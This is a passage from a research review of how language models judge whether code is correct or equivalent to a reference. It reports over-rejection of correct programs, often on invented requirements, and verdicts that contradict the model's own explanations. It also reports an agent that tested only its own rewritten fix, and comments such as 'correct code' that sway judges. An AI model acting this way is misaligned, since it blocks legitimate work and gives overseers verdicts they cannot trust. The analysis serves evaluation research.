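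Accuracy didn't rise on every kind of pair either. On the C programs with deleted code, Qwen2.5 fell from 50.5% at 7B to 42.8% at 72B, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.5%. A bias toward one answer can't by itself push a score below 50% on a balanced test, so these larger models must have accepted broken pairs more often than equivalent ones. With 400 pairs, 38.5% is too far below 50% to be due to chance, but the reason is unclear.

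### The same model on different pairs

Llama-3.1-8B rejected only 2% to 7% of the broken pairs in Sun and colleagues' contest programs. It scored 84% on their balanced sample from SeqCoBench, a benchmark of short functions with small edits. Half the pairs in that sample were broken, so it must have rejected at least 68% of them to reach that score.

Llama-3.1-8B's result doesn't show that it detects small edits. If about two thirds of the broken pairs were unrelated programs, as in the full test set, a model that rejected all of those and accepted everything else would score 83%. Llama-3.1-8B's result is almost exactly what we'd expect from a model that recognizes when two programs do different jobs but misses nearly every flipped operator. We'd need separate results for the flipped copies to know whether it detects them.

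On EquiBench's assembly pairs, the same model rejected 99% of the equivalent programs. So it can accept or reject nearly everything, depending on what it is shown.

Mistral-7B's accuracy also varies with the type of program pair. It scored at chance level (50.2% to 50.7%) on EquiBench's three sets of contest pairs but 73.8% on the assembly pairs, higher than GPT-4o (65.2%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.0%). GPT-OSS-20B rejected 38% of the equivalent same-language contest pairs, but its accuracy on SeqCoBench was 95%, so it rejected at most 10% of the equivalent pairs there. It is strict mainly when two people wrote the programs independently.

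A model's results can differ between studies even on the same benchmark. Sun and colleagues report 50% for Mistral-7B on SeqCoBench. Oza and colleagues tested the same version of the model and found that it accepted 98.1% of the equivalent pairs and rejected 81.1% of the broken ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 90%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54% on EquiBench's renamed contest programs in Sun and colleagues' run and 75.5% in Li and colleagues' own run. The prompts and the software that ran the models differed, and no one has tested which of these matters. This is another reason to compare how much models lean toward accepting or rejecting programs only within a single study.

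### Newer models

Oza and colleagues tested models from several generations on the same pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model accepted after the researchers' edits, first for pairs made from copies of one program and then for pairs of independently written correct solutions. A good judge would accept most pairs in the "sound" columns and few in the "broken" columns.

| Model | Copies, sound | Copies, broken | Independent, sound | Independent, broken |
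|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0 | 99.8 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 98.0 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 19.0 | 71.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5 | 9.5 | 70.7 | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5 | 7.0 | 54.8 | 7.4 |

DeepSeek-Coder accepted everything, including about 98% of pairs that solved entirely different problems. (The paper's EquiBench results for this model show the opposite lean. They conflict with the paper's own statement that the model favours "yes" on every dataset, so two columns may have been swapped.)

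GPT-5.1 accepted 7% of broken copies, compared with 19% for GPT-4o, but it also accepted fewer sound ones. Its $d'$ on copies is about 2.8, the same as GPT-4o's, while $c$ moved from −0.5 to +0.1. It therefore caught more faults because it was stricter, not because it was better at telling broken copies from sound ones. On independently written solutions, its discrimination was slightly higher than GPT-4o's (1.6 against 1.3), but it became so strict that it rejected 45% of the sound pairs. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model of the same generation, had higher discrimination on copies, about 3.5, and kept GPT-4o's mild lean towards acceptance. These results come from only eight contest problems, so small differences between the models may not hold elsewhere.

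On short functions, the best models make very few errors of either kind. Saghatchian and colleagues asked five models to reason step by step about functions with one to five edits. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B judged 99.69% of the pairs correctly, so its false acceptance rate on them can't be above 0.62%. By the same calculation, the rate is at most 3.7% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 98.16%, and 10.6% for Mistral-Small-24B, which scored 94.71%. Mistral-Small's accuracy fell from 98.9% with one edit to 91.9% with five, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 78.6% to 60.7%.

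GPT-4.1-nano scored only 55.49% because it accepted 11.64% of the equivalent pairs. A weak model can therefore be extremely strict as well as extremely lenient.

The newest separate rates for equivalent and broken pairs are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of Java methods that human reviewers had labelled and chained up to ten pairs, feeding each method's output into the next. The first methods of each pair form one program and the second methods form the other. A task is equivalent if every pair in the chain is equivalent, and broken if exactly one is not. The models had to judge whether the two programs were equivalent without running any code.

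| Pairs in the chain | GPT-5.6-Sol, equivalent right | GPT-5.6-Sol, broken right | Kimi-K3, equivalent right | Kimi-K3, broken right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 93.0% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 100.0% | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 100.0% | 85.7% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 45.8% | 98.8% | 51.3% | 94.0% |

These percentages correspond to one error for GPT-5.6-Sol and 13 for Kimi-K3 out of 209 broken tasks. Both models rejected more and more equivalent programs as the chains grew longer. Some decline in accuracy is natural, because a model has to judge every pair in a chain equivalent before it can accept. But if GPT-5.6-Sol had judged each pair separately, with its 97.7% accuracy on single pairs, it would have accepted about 79% of the ten-pair chains ($0.977^{10} \approx 0.79$). It was right on only 45.8%. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to models answering "not equivalent"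 where no difference exists. They also count a run as an error if it reaches its token limit without a verdict, which may account for some of the failures on long chains.

The low false acceptance rates may also partly reflect how the pairs were selected. Fang and colleagues kept a non-equivalent pair only if two separate methods of generating tests both exposed the difference, which left only 159 of the 852 pairs that reviewers had labelled non-equivalent. The discarded pairs include some that the reviewers had mislabelled, but probably also those with the subtlest differences, which a model is most likely to miss.

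*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested whether several other recent models could recognise faulty refactorings. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing its behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one of the 41 cases in which the behaviour had changed, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B each missed three, or about 7%. The other 185 cases were refactorings that no longer compiled, and GPT-OSS-20B did much worse on these than the rest. Because these counts cover only faulty refactorings, a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, so they can't show whether a model tends to accept or reject code.

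Sun and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on the 81 pairs that GPT-o4-mini had persistently got wrong. On 24 of them, all three models were wrong. These results can't be used to estimate error rates for Claude or Gemini, because the pairs were chosen for being hard for GPT-o4-mini and 17 had faulty labels.

A search in December 2026 found no separate rates on equivalent and broken pairs for the strongest public models at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. These models may not over-reject as GPT-5.6-Sol does, since even GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano, which belong to the same generation, differ a lot.

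OpenAI's models come closest to a family pattern. GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol all reject many equivalent programs in at least one of these benchmarks, but GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano lean slightly towards acceptance on edited copies. A ranking of developers on one form of the question also does not hold on the other. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was more likely than GPT-4o to accept incorrect programs when models judged single programs against a description.

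### Harder problems

Task difficulty can matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-o4-mini accepts 5.5% of broken same-language pairs on the easiest contest problems and 33.3% on the hardest, mainly because it gets worse at telling broken pairs from correct ones.

The 33.3% may rest on very few pairs, since it equals 8 out of 24, and the matching acceptance rate for equivalent pairs, 54.2%, equals 13 out of 24. With so few pairs, the actual rate of false acceptance could easily be 15% or 50%. The trend is better supported, because Sun and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to 2,969 verdicts from all difficulty levels. In that model, each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 0.7 for equivalent pairs and 1.6 for broken ones.

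Longer programs also had more false acceptances, but length had no clear effect of its own once the statistical model controlled for difficulty and the other factors. Hard problems tend to have longer solutions, so difficulty seems to explain the pattern.

Other models respond to difficulty differently. Oza and colleagues repeated their tests at five levels of difficulty, rated by the contest site Codeforces from 900 (for beginners) to 2200. The next table gives the percentage of pairs that GPT-4o accepted at the lowest and highest levels.

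| Type of pair | Rating 900 | Rating 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, independent solutions | 73 | 10 |
| A correct and a failed solution | 33 | 5 |
| Copies with sound edits | 97 | 91 |
| Copies with breaking edits | 19 | 28 |

As the problems got harder, GPT-4o became much stricter on independently written programs. At the highest level it rejected nearly all the broken pairs, but also 90% of the equivalent ones. On edited copies, it accepted more of the broken programs as difficulty rose, as GPT-o4-mini does on contest pairs. The change isn't smooth. GPT-4o accepted 18% of the equivalent independent pairs at a rating of 1600 and 46% at 1900, so the particular problems at each level probably have a large influence.

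Mistral-7B instead became more lenient as the problems got harder. It accepted about 12% of pairs whose programs solved two different problems at a difficulty rating of 900, and about 79% at 2200, the highest level. A model's false acceptance rate on hard code is likely to differ from its rate on easy code, but only testing can show whether it will be higher or lower.

### What training changes

The comparisons above can't show whether size, data or training method causes a model to over-accept, because they involve finished models that differ in all three. A developer could in principle find out where the tendency comes from by testing a model after each stage of training.

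Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, gives the most direct evidence. Oza and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs from contest problems that were not in the test. The share of broken copies that the models accepted fell from 100% to 11% for DeepSeek-Coder, from nearly 100% to 23% for Mistral-7B and from 69.5% to 17.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They still accepted between 87% and 97% of the sound copies. For Qwen, $d'$ on copies rose from about 1.5 to 2.8, so the training made it better at telling sound copies from broken ones as well as stricter.

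The improvement was much smaller on human mistakes. After fine-tuning, Mistral-7B accepted 64% of unedited pairs of correct solutions, down from 90%, and 40% of pairs in which one solution had failed, down from 75%. Its $d'$ stayed at about 0.6 while $c$ moved from −1.0 to almost zero, so training had removed its bias towards accepting without making it better at recognising faulty submissions. Qwen hardly changed on these pairs, accepting 57% of those with a failed solution before training and 54% after. Learning to detect artificial edits apparently did little to help either model find the bugs that people write.

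The mix of answers in the training data may have contributed to the shift. A quarter of the edited pairs were equivalent, compared with half of the unedited ones, so about 62% of the correct answers in the combined set were "no". A model could become stricter just by learning that "no" is the more common answer. Training on equal numbers of each answer would test this.

Evidence on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is less direct. DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model R1, starting from the same base model as its ordinary chat model V3. On EquiBench's assembly pairs, R1 accepted more of the equivalent programs than V3 (57.5% against 44%) and fewer of the broken ones (1% against 5.5%). R1 was therefore better at telling equivalent programs from broken ones, while its overall tendency to accept programs was little different. But R1 also writes out long reasoning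 before it answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the extra reasoning.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may teach models to search for a counterexample and to reject a program when they are unsure. That would fit the strictness of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.6-Sol. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may also make some models too ready to say yes. Both ideas are conjecture. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B are both instruction-tuned, yet one accepts nearly all broken contest pairs while the other has almost no bias toward accepting or rejecting.

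## Judging code against a description, without a reference program

When a model compares a program with a reference program, the reference defines what the code should do. A reviewer usually has only a written requirement, so a model in that role must work out both what the requirement asks for and what the code does. Suppose the requirement is "count the numbers above the limit" and the code contains `v >= limit`. The model has to understand that "above" excludes the limit itself and notice that `>=` includes it. It can't find the fault by comparing texts, because it has no reference program where the same line uses `>`.

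Descriptions can also be vague or wrong. If a requirement doesn't mention empty lists, a function that crashes on one may or may not be correct. One MBPP exercise that Farrag examined asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. It gives 4 as the answer for 5, although 4! is 24, which isn't divisible by 5. A model can therefore accept a broken program because it misread the requirement, or reject a sound one because it added a condition that isn't in the description. The first studies found mostly false acceptance, and most recent ones have found mostly false rejection.

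### Near misses written by models

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, tested models on "counterfeits", plausible but wrong programs written by other models. They randomly sampled many solutions to each problem from CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder, and kept the wrong ones that passed a weak check. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, a wrong program had to pass at least 10% of the tests. On interview problems from the site LeetCode, it had to finish in time without crashing. On ODEX, whose tasks use Python libraries, it only had to be valid Python under 500 characters long.

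Each of the 12 test sets used one generator and one source of problems, with five correct programs and five counterfeits per problem. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the open models' verdicts were decided by a vote over ten attempts. CodeLlama-34B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time. They did much better on correct programs than on counterfeits, so they leaned towards acceptance. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and did not lean towards acceptance.

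Gu and colleagues found no sign that models were fooled more easily by their own mistakes than by those of other models, and counterfeits from weaker generators were as hard to detect as those from stronger ones. A model's ability to solve a problem was also a poor predictor of how well it judged other solutions to it. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted a bracket-matching function that only checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When asked to write the function itself, it correctly required each closing bracket to come after its opening one. In another case, GPT-4 noticed that a function ignored capital consonants but accepted it after assuming that all input would be lower-case.

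The filters were lenient, and the team says that people could easily spot many of the counterfeits. Accuracy of 60% on these programs therefore suggests that the judges are weak more than that the bugs are very subtle. The GPT-4 result is less certain because the team tested GPT-4 on only some of the sets.

In a later study, a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, still accepted half of the wrong implementations. For *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions against their descriptions, and GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. They first removed problems with unreliable tests, including 27 whose tests passed a function that was empty or only returned a fixed value. Farrag, reviewing this work, notes that the judges also underestimated the correctness of functions written by people,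 so the direction of the error can depend on who wrote the code.

### Over-rejection in requirement checking

By March 2026 the pattern had reversed. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen paired a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of 40 classic algorithms with one known defect each). One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of broken programs that the model accepted, followed by the percentage of correct programs that it rejected.

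| Model | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | verdict only | 2 / 26 | 4 / 36 | 11 / 35 |
| GPT-4o | explain and fix | 0 / 73 | 0 / 88 | 5 / 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | verdict only | 9 / 26 | 10 / 35 | 23 / 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | explain and fix | 5 / 34 | 8 / 40 | 18 / 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | verdict only | 2 / 26 | 7 / 59 | 5 / 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | explain and fix | 1 / 36 | 5 / 62 | 3 / 50 |
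| Llama-3.1-8B | verdict only | 17 / 57 | 4 / 75 | 28 / 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | explain and fix | 6 / 84 | 2 / 88 | 30 / 78 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | verdict only | 7 / 36 | 5 / 61 | 40 / 40 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | explain and fix | 5 / 49 | 4 / 74 | 28 / 63 |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every broken pair in Sun and colleagues' contest programs, but here it is biased toward rejecting programs. With the verdict-only prompt, this bias is strongest on MBPP, where the model's $c$ is about +1.2.

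GPT-4o's verdicts changed most under the richer prompts. On HumanEval, asking for an explanation raised its false rejection rate from 26% to 59%, and asking for a fix as well raised it to 73%. Its threshold $c$ rose from about 0.6 to 1.7, while its discrimination $d'$ fell from about 2.6 to 2.1. The longer prompt therefore made GPT-4o much stricter and, if anything, slightly worse at telling correct programs from broken ones. Mistral-Small became more lenient when asked only for an explanation, rejecting fewer correct HumanEval programs (31%) and accepting more broken ones (15%).

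The full prompt asks for the verdict first, and for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is no, so the written explanation can't have informed the verdict. Requesting an explanation and a fix changed the answer, perhaps because asking for a fix suggests that something is broken.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by the reason given. Nearly half (48%) alleged a logic error, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description, 13% alleged a boundary error, and 12% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

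Some explanations contradicted the verdict, in different ways for different models. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it had usually rejected code while describing it as correct (93% of 61 cases). Gemini 2.0 Flash had usually accepted code while describing a defect in it (88% of 147), much as GPT-4 did with the capital consonants. GPT-4o itself sorted the explanations, so these percentages are approximate.

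### The replication on audited programs

In November 2026 Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and also checked the benchmark. The released code for MBPP defined its tests but never called them, so every function that loaded passed. The 533 MBPP pairs shared only 91 correct programs, so one bad label could count against a model about six times. Of the buggy MBPP variants, 277 didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the model is prompted to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of the 277 were correct programs labelled as buggy.

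The table shows how the average false rejection rate changed with the models and then with the labels.

| Models and scoring | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels corrected further | 3.7% | 5.9% |

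The replication confirmed that the longer prompt, which asks for an explanation and a fix, increases false rejection. On the audited programs the rate rose for all six models, by between 2.6 and 8.3 percentage points. Under the original scoring it rose by a factor of 1.37, similar to the 1.45 in the first study. But the absolute increase is now far smaller, at about two more false rejections per hundred correct programs with the corrected labels. With those labels, false acceptance stays near 1% for either prompt. The true rate of false rejection may be slightly above the last row's figures, because Farrag searched for hidden defects mainly in programs that some model had rejected.

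In return, the longer prompt gives a developer an explanation and a proposed fix to check. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, the fix passed the tests 93% of the time, and other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the actual defect. The early complaint that richer prompts produce mostly unfounded objections doesn't hold for these models on these short functions.

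Stronger models were less affected. With the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Letting a model run code didn't necessarily help. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, accepted none of 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of 143 labelled correct (18%). It executed commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. It ran the program as given in only one review, so it almost never tested whether its objection to the original program was right.

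### Hardware code, and reasoning before the verdict

The same lean appears with Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 designs, each with a specification, a correct module and a buggy one. The models judged one module at a time. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but one accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 26% of the buggy modules and rejected 41% of the correct ones.

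The best reviewers rarely rejected correct modules or accepted buggy ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of correct modules and accepted 3.5% of buggy ones. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of buggy modules, but it rejected 59% of correct ones. Measuring only false acceptance would make GPT-4.1 look like the better reviewer.

Mahmud also tried a prompt that asked the model to trace the circuit step by step before deciding, whereas the standard prompt asked for the verdict first and then a reason. The table shows the four models whose false rejection rates fell most. The last two columns give $d'$ and $c$, calculated from the published rates.

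| Model | Order | Broken accepted | Sound rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | verdict first | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.9 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | reason first | 8.8% | 19.3% | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | verdict first | 2.6% | 53.5% | 1.8 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | reason first | 14.0% | 18.4% | 2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | verdict first | 3.5% | 38.6% | 2.1 | +0.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | reason first | 3.5% | 15.8% | 2.8 | +0.4 |
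| Llama 3.3 70B | verdict first | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | reason first | 36.0% | 28.9% | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Only Gemma clearly became a better judge. The two GPT models mostly became less strict and accepted more bugs, up from 2.6% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. A team that worries more about missed bugs than false alarms might not want this change, even though accuracy rose by 12 points.

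A further experiment tested the order of reason and verdict separately from the instruction to trace the code. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, even without that instruction. Asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict didn't help. With the verdict first, Gemma once labeled a module correct, then wrote that it computed XOR where the specification required the opposite, XNOR.

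This suggests a narrower reading of the GPT-4o result, in which an explanation can correct the verdict only if it comes first. But order isn't the only factor. Most of Farrag's models ran with their default reasoning settings and Claude Haiku at high effort, and asking for an explanation and a fix still made all of them stricter.

### What sways a verdict

Comments and variable names can change a model's verdict even though they don't affect what the code does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took human-written solutions to AtCoder beginner contests, 200 correct and 200 wrong in each of five languages. They removed the original comments and then made six superficial edits. The table shows, in percentage points, how each edit changed the share of Python programs GPT-4o accepted. Before the edits, it accepted 84.7% of the correct programs and 36.9% of the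 wrong ones.

| Edit | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A comment reading "correct code" | +7.5 | +12.1 |
| A comment saying that an expert wrote it | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | +2.6 | +7.7 |
| A function that the program never calls | −7.0 | −4.1 |
| A comment saying that a beginner wrote it | −5.1 | −7.9 |
| Comments that misdescribe the program | −24.2 | −19.4 |

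Most of the edits moved the acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs in the same direction, so they acted mainly on the threshold. The comment "correct code" raised acceptance most consistently, doing so in every model and language, and its effect was strongest in the Llama models. With the comment, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 83% of correct and 42% of wrong Python programs, up from 49% and 17%. Its $c$ fell from about +0.5 to −0.4, so the comment changed it from over-rejecting to over-accepting without reducing its discrimination.

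Misleading comments had the largest effect in the other direction, changing accuracy by 15 points on average over all models and languages. This effect is less clearly irrational, because a comment that describes a different task is a warning sign in real code, although the model's job here was to judge what the program does. Comments about a beginner changed accuracy by 5.6 points on average and nearly always pushed models towards rejection. Comments about an expert had a weaker and less consistent effect. Random variable names changed accuracy by 4.3 points and pushed models towards acceptance in 80% of cases.

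Adding one unused function did not shift judgments in a consistent direction, but adding several did. With eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of wrong Python programs, up from 37%, and 89% of correct ones, up from 80%. The added code made the programs about five times as long, so length alone may explain the increase. Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging reduced some of these effects but lowered its average accuracy from 72% to 67%.

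Larger models weren't reliably more resistant: misleading comments affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini. Moon and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current ones. They didn't test whether a reference program would weaken the influence of comments and names.

### Programs with hidden faults

False acceptance rates are higher than in the recent studies when the bugs are harder to find. *VIBEPASS*, a Salesforce benchmark (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), contains 173 wrong programs that language models wrote for contest problems, nearly all of medium or high difficulty. Each program passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests, and half pass at least 71%. The most common faults are missing edge cases, wrong conditions and off-by-one errors. Twelve models had to decide whether each program was buggy and, if so, supply a test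 that exposed the bug.

On average, the models recognised 71.4% of the programs as buggy, a false acceptance rate of about 29%. The rate ranged from 15% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Every program in the set is wrong, so these figures can't show whether the models lean towards acceptance.

Three of the twelve also took Mahmud's test of circuit designs:

| Model | Buggy Verilog accepted | Hidden faults accepted |
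|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.8% | 26% |

The comparison is loose because the languages and prompts differ as well as the bugs. But for the same models, false acceptance rates are about 8 to 22 times as high for hidden faults, a far larger difference than most prompt changes make.

A second part of the experiment helps explain these errors. Bansal and colleagues also told the models that every program was buggy and asked for a test that exposed the bug. The models produced a working test for 71% of the programs they had correctly judged buggy, but for only 34% of those they had wrongly accepted. So in about two thirds of the false acceptances, the model couldn't demonstrate the fault even when it had been told there was one. Making the model more inclined to reject programs would have corrected these verdicts, but without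 any evidence to support them. A stricter threshold or a longer search might correct the remaining third, although some of the successful tests could be due to ordinary variation between runs.

### Why the direction changed

Early studies found over-acceptance, while later ones found over-rejection. Newer models, richer prompts, faulty labels and more obvious bugs could each explain the change. Each explanation has some support, but the four factors affect different parts of the result.

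Newer models are better judges, which lowers both error rates. With the original scoring, the replication's models rejected 14.9% of correct programs, compared with 41.9% in the original study, and accepted 6.8% of buggy ones, compared with 11.5%. Farrag changed the settings along with the models, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone. A general improvement also doesn't explain a change in which error is more common. GPT-4o is stronger evidence against this explanation, because the more common error changes even within that one model. With the verdict-only prompt, it accepted 2% of buggy HumanEval programs and rejected 26% of correct ones. On the contest programs that Moon and colleagues used, it accepted 37% of wrong Python solutions and rejected 15% of correct ones.

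More obvious bugs probably explain much of that difference. The lean $c$ depends on both error rates, so it rises when the bugs get easier, even if the model treats correct programs as before. GPT-4o's $c$ on the Python contest programs is about −0.3. If it had accepted only 2.4% of the wrong programs, as on HumanEval, while still accepting the same share of correct ones, $c$ would have been about +0.5. The model would seem to have switched from over-acceptance to over-rejection without becoming stricter. Mahmud's hardware designs give more controlled evidence. On 42 designs that had both a real bug and an artificial one, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Their false rejection rate was nearly the same in both cases (22% and 21%).

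Easy bugs can't explain why models reject so much correct code. GPT-4o rejected correct short, simple functions more often than correct contest solutions. The prompts are a likely cause, since Moon and colleagues asked for reasoning while Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first. Vague descriptions are another likely cause, since MBPP tasks are often a single sentence, while contest problems usually specify the input format and its limits. In the replication's audited Python programs, with the verdict-only prompt, the newer models rejected 11.8% of correct MBPP programs and 5.5% of correct HumanEval programs. Asking for explanations and fixes increases over-rejection, but models also over-reject when they give only a verdict.

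Faulty labels matter most for the best models, because those models make few errors of their own. Correcting the labels removed about two thirds of the replication's apparent false rejections, but it couldn't plausibly remove most of GPT-4o's 73%. Correct code can also be mislabeled as buggy. In the first version of the hardware benchmark, six of 120 "buggy" modules failed only because of quirks in the simulation, and those six accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent false acceptances.

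Much of the fall in false acceptance comes from better models and bugs that are easier to spot, while the high false rejection rates come more from prompts, vague requirements and bad labels. How much each factor contributes is uncertain because the studies changed several at once. Testing current models on the 2024 counterfeits, once with the verdict first and once with the reasoning first, would separate the effects of the model and the prompt from the effect of the bugs.

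## Does the error come from resemblance to correct code?

Resemblance explains some false acceptances, but probably not most. Models that judged programs against a written description, with no reference program for comparison, still accepted many with hidden faults. When a reference is present, some models tend to accept near-copies of it, perhaps because they look almost the same, while others reject near-copies that are correct.

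### What the hypothesis predicts

The hypothesis is that among programs with the same true label, a model accepts more of those that resemble the reference. The label has to be held fixed because some benchmarks make their broken programs look more like the reference than their sound ones, and others do the reverse. If a model went by appearance alone, it would answer as follows:

| | Equivalent | Broken |
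|---|---|---|
| **Similar to the reference** | accepts, correctly | accepts, wrongly |
| **Dissimilar** | refuses, wrongly | refuses, correctly |

In a weaker version of the hypothesis, the program's behaviour also has some effect on the model's judgement. Acceptance then only has to be higher in the top row than in the bottom row of each column. The hypothesis fails if acceptance stays level or falls as resemblance to correct code grows.

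The simplest measure of resemblance between two programs is text overlap. CodeBLEU combines the overlap of short token sequences with overlap in the programs' syntax trees and in the flow of data between variables. Embedding similarity uses a trained model such as CodeBERT to turn each program into a list of numbers, then measures how close the two lists are. CodeBLEU and embedding similarity may capture some of what the code does as well as how it looks.

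A correlation between resemblance and false acceptance does not prove that resemblance causes the error. A contest submission that closely resembles a correct one may fail on one input in a thousand, while one with the wrong algorithm may fail on most inputs. A model unaffected by appearance would probably still accept more of the first kind, because the fault is harder to find. The cleanest test is to put the same fault into a near-copy of a correct program and into a rewrite of it.

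### Similarity and GPT-o4-mini's verdicts

The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from one model, GPT-o4-mini. Sun and colleagues sorted its contest pairs into bins by similarity and used Spearman's ρ to check whether the rate of "yes" answers rose with similarity. Spearman's ρ compares two rankings and equals 1 if the rate rises at every step.

| Measure | Equivalent pairs | Broken pairs |
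|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | ρ = 0.87 (p = 0.001) | ρ = 0.70 (p = 0.025) |
| CodeBERT embedding | not among the significant measures | ρ = 0.76 (p = 0.011) |
| Plain text overlap | significant (p < 0.05) | not significant (p = 0.138) |

Both columns go in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The p-values imply only about ten bins, and ρ measures how steadily acceptance rises, not by how much, so a rise from 5% to 7% could give the same ρ as a rise from 5% to 50%. The team also tried six measures. The strictest correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and neither result for broken pairs would pass.

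The results also don't rule out an effect of text overlap. With ten bins, a p-value of 0.138 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so the test may have been too small to detect a real effect.

A better idea of size comes from Sun and colleagues' regression on same-language pairs, the source of the difficulty effects given earlier. Leaving out the terms for programming language and code length, it has this form:

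$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.79 - 3.76B - 0.35D + 0.80BD + 0.21S$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model answers "yes", $B$ is 1 for a broken pair and 0 for an equivalent one, $D$ is difficulty and $S$ is CodeBLEU. Judging by the standard errors, $D$ and $S$ appear to be scaled so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation.

The true label, equivalent or broken, has by far the largest effect on acceptance. Being broken multiplies the odds of acceptance by 0.023, while an increase of one standard deviation in CodeBLEU multiplies them by 1.236. For an average C++ pair, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 86% if the pair is equivalent and 12% if it is broken. CodeBLEU would have to change by almost 18 standard deviations to match the effect of the label.

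That comparison shows that GPT-o4-mini is a fairly good judge, but it doesn't settle what causes its errors. A factor can have little influence on verdicts overall and still matter a lot for the few that are wrong. A better comparison looks only at broken pairs:

| Broken C++ pairs | Two standard deviations below average | Average | Two above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying CodeBLEU | 8% accepted | 12% | 18% |
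| Varying difficulty | 5% accepted | 12% | 26% |

The false acceptance rate roughly doubles from very dissimilar to very similar pairs, but it is still 8% for the very dissimilar ones, about two thirds of the average. If the effect is causal, resemblance could account for perhaps a third of this model's false acceptances, but difficulty matters more.

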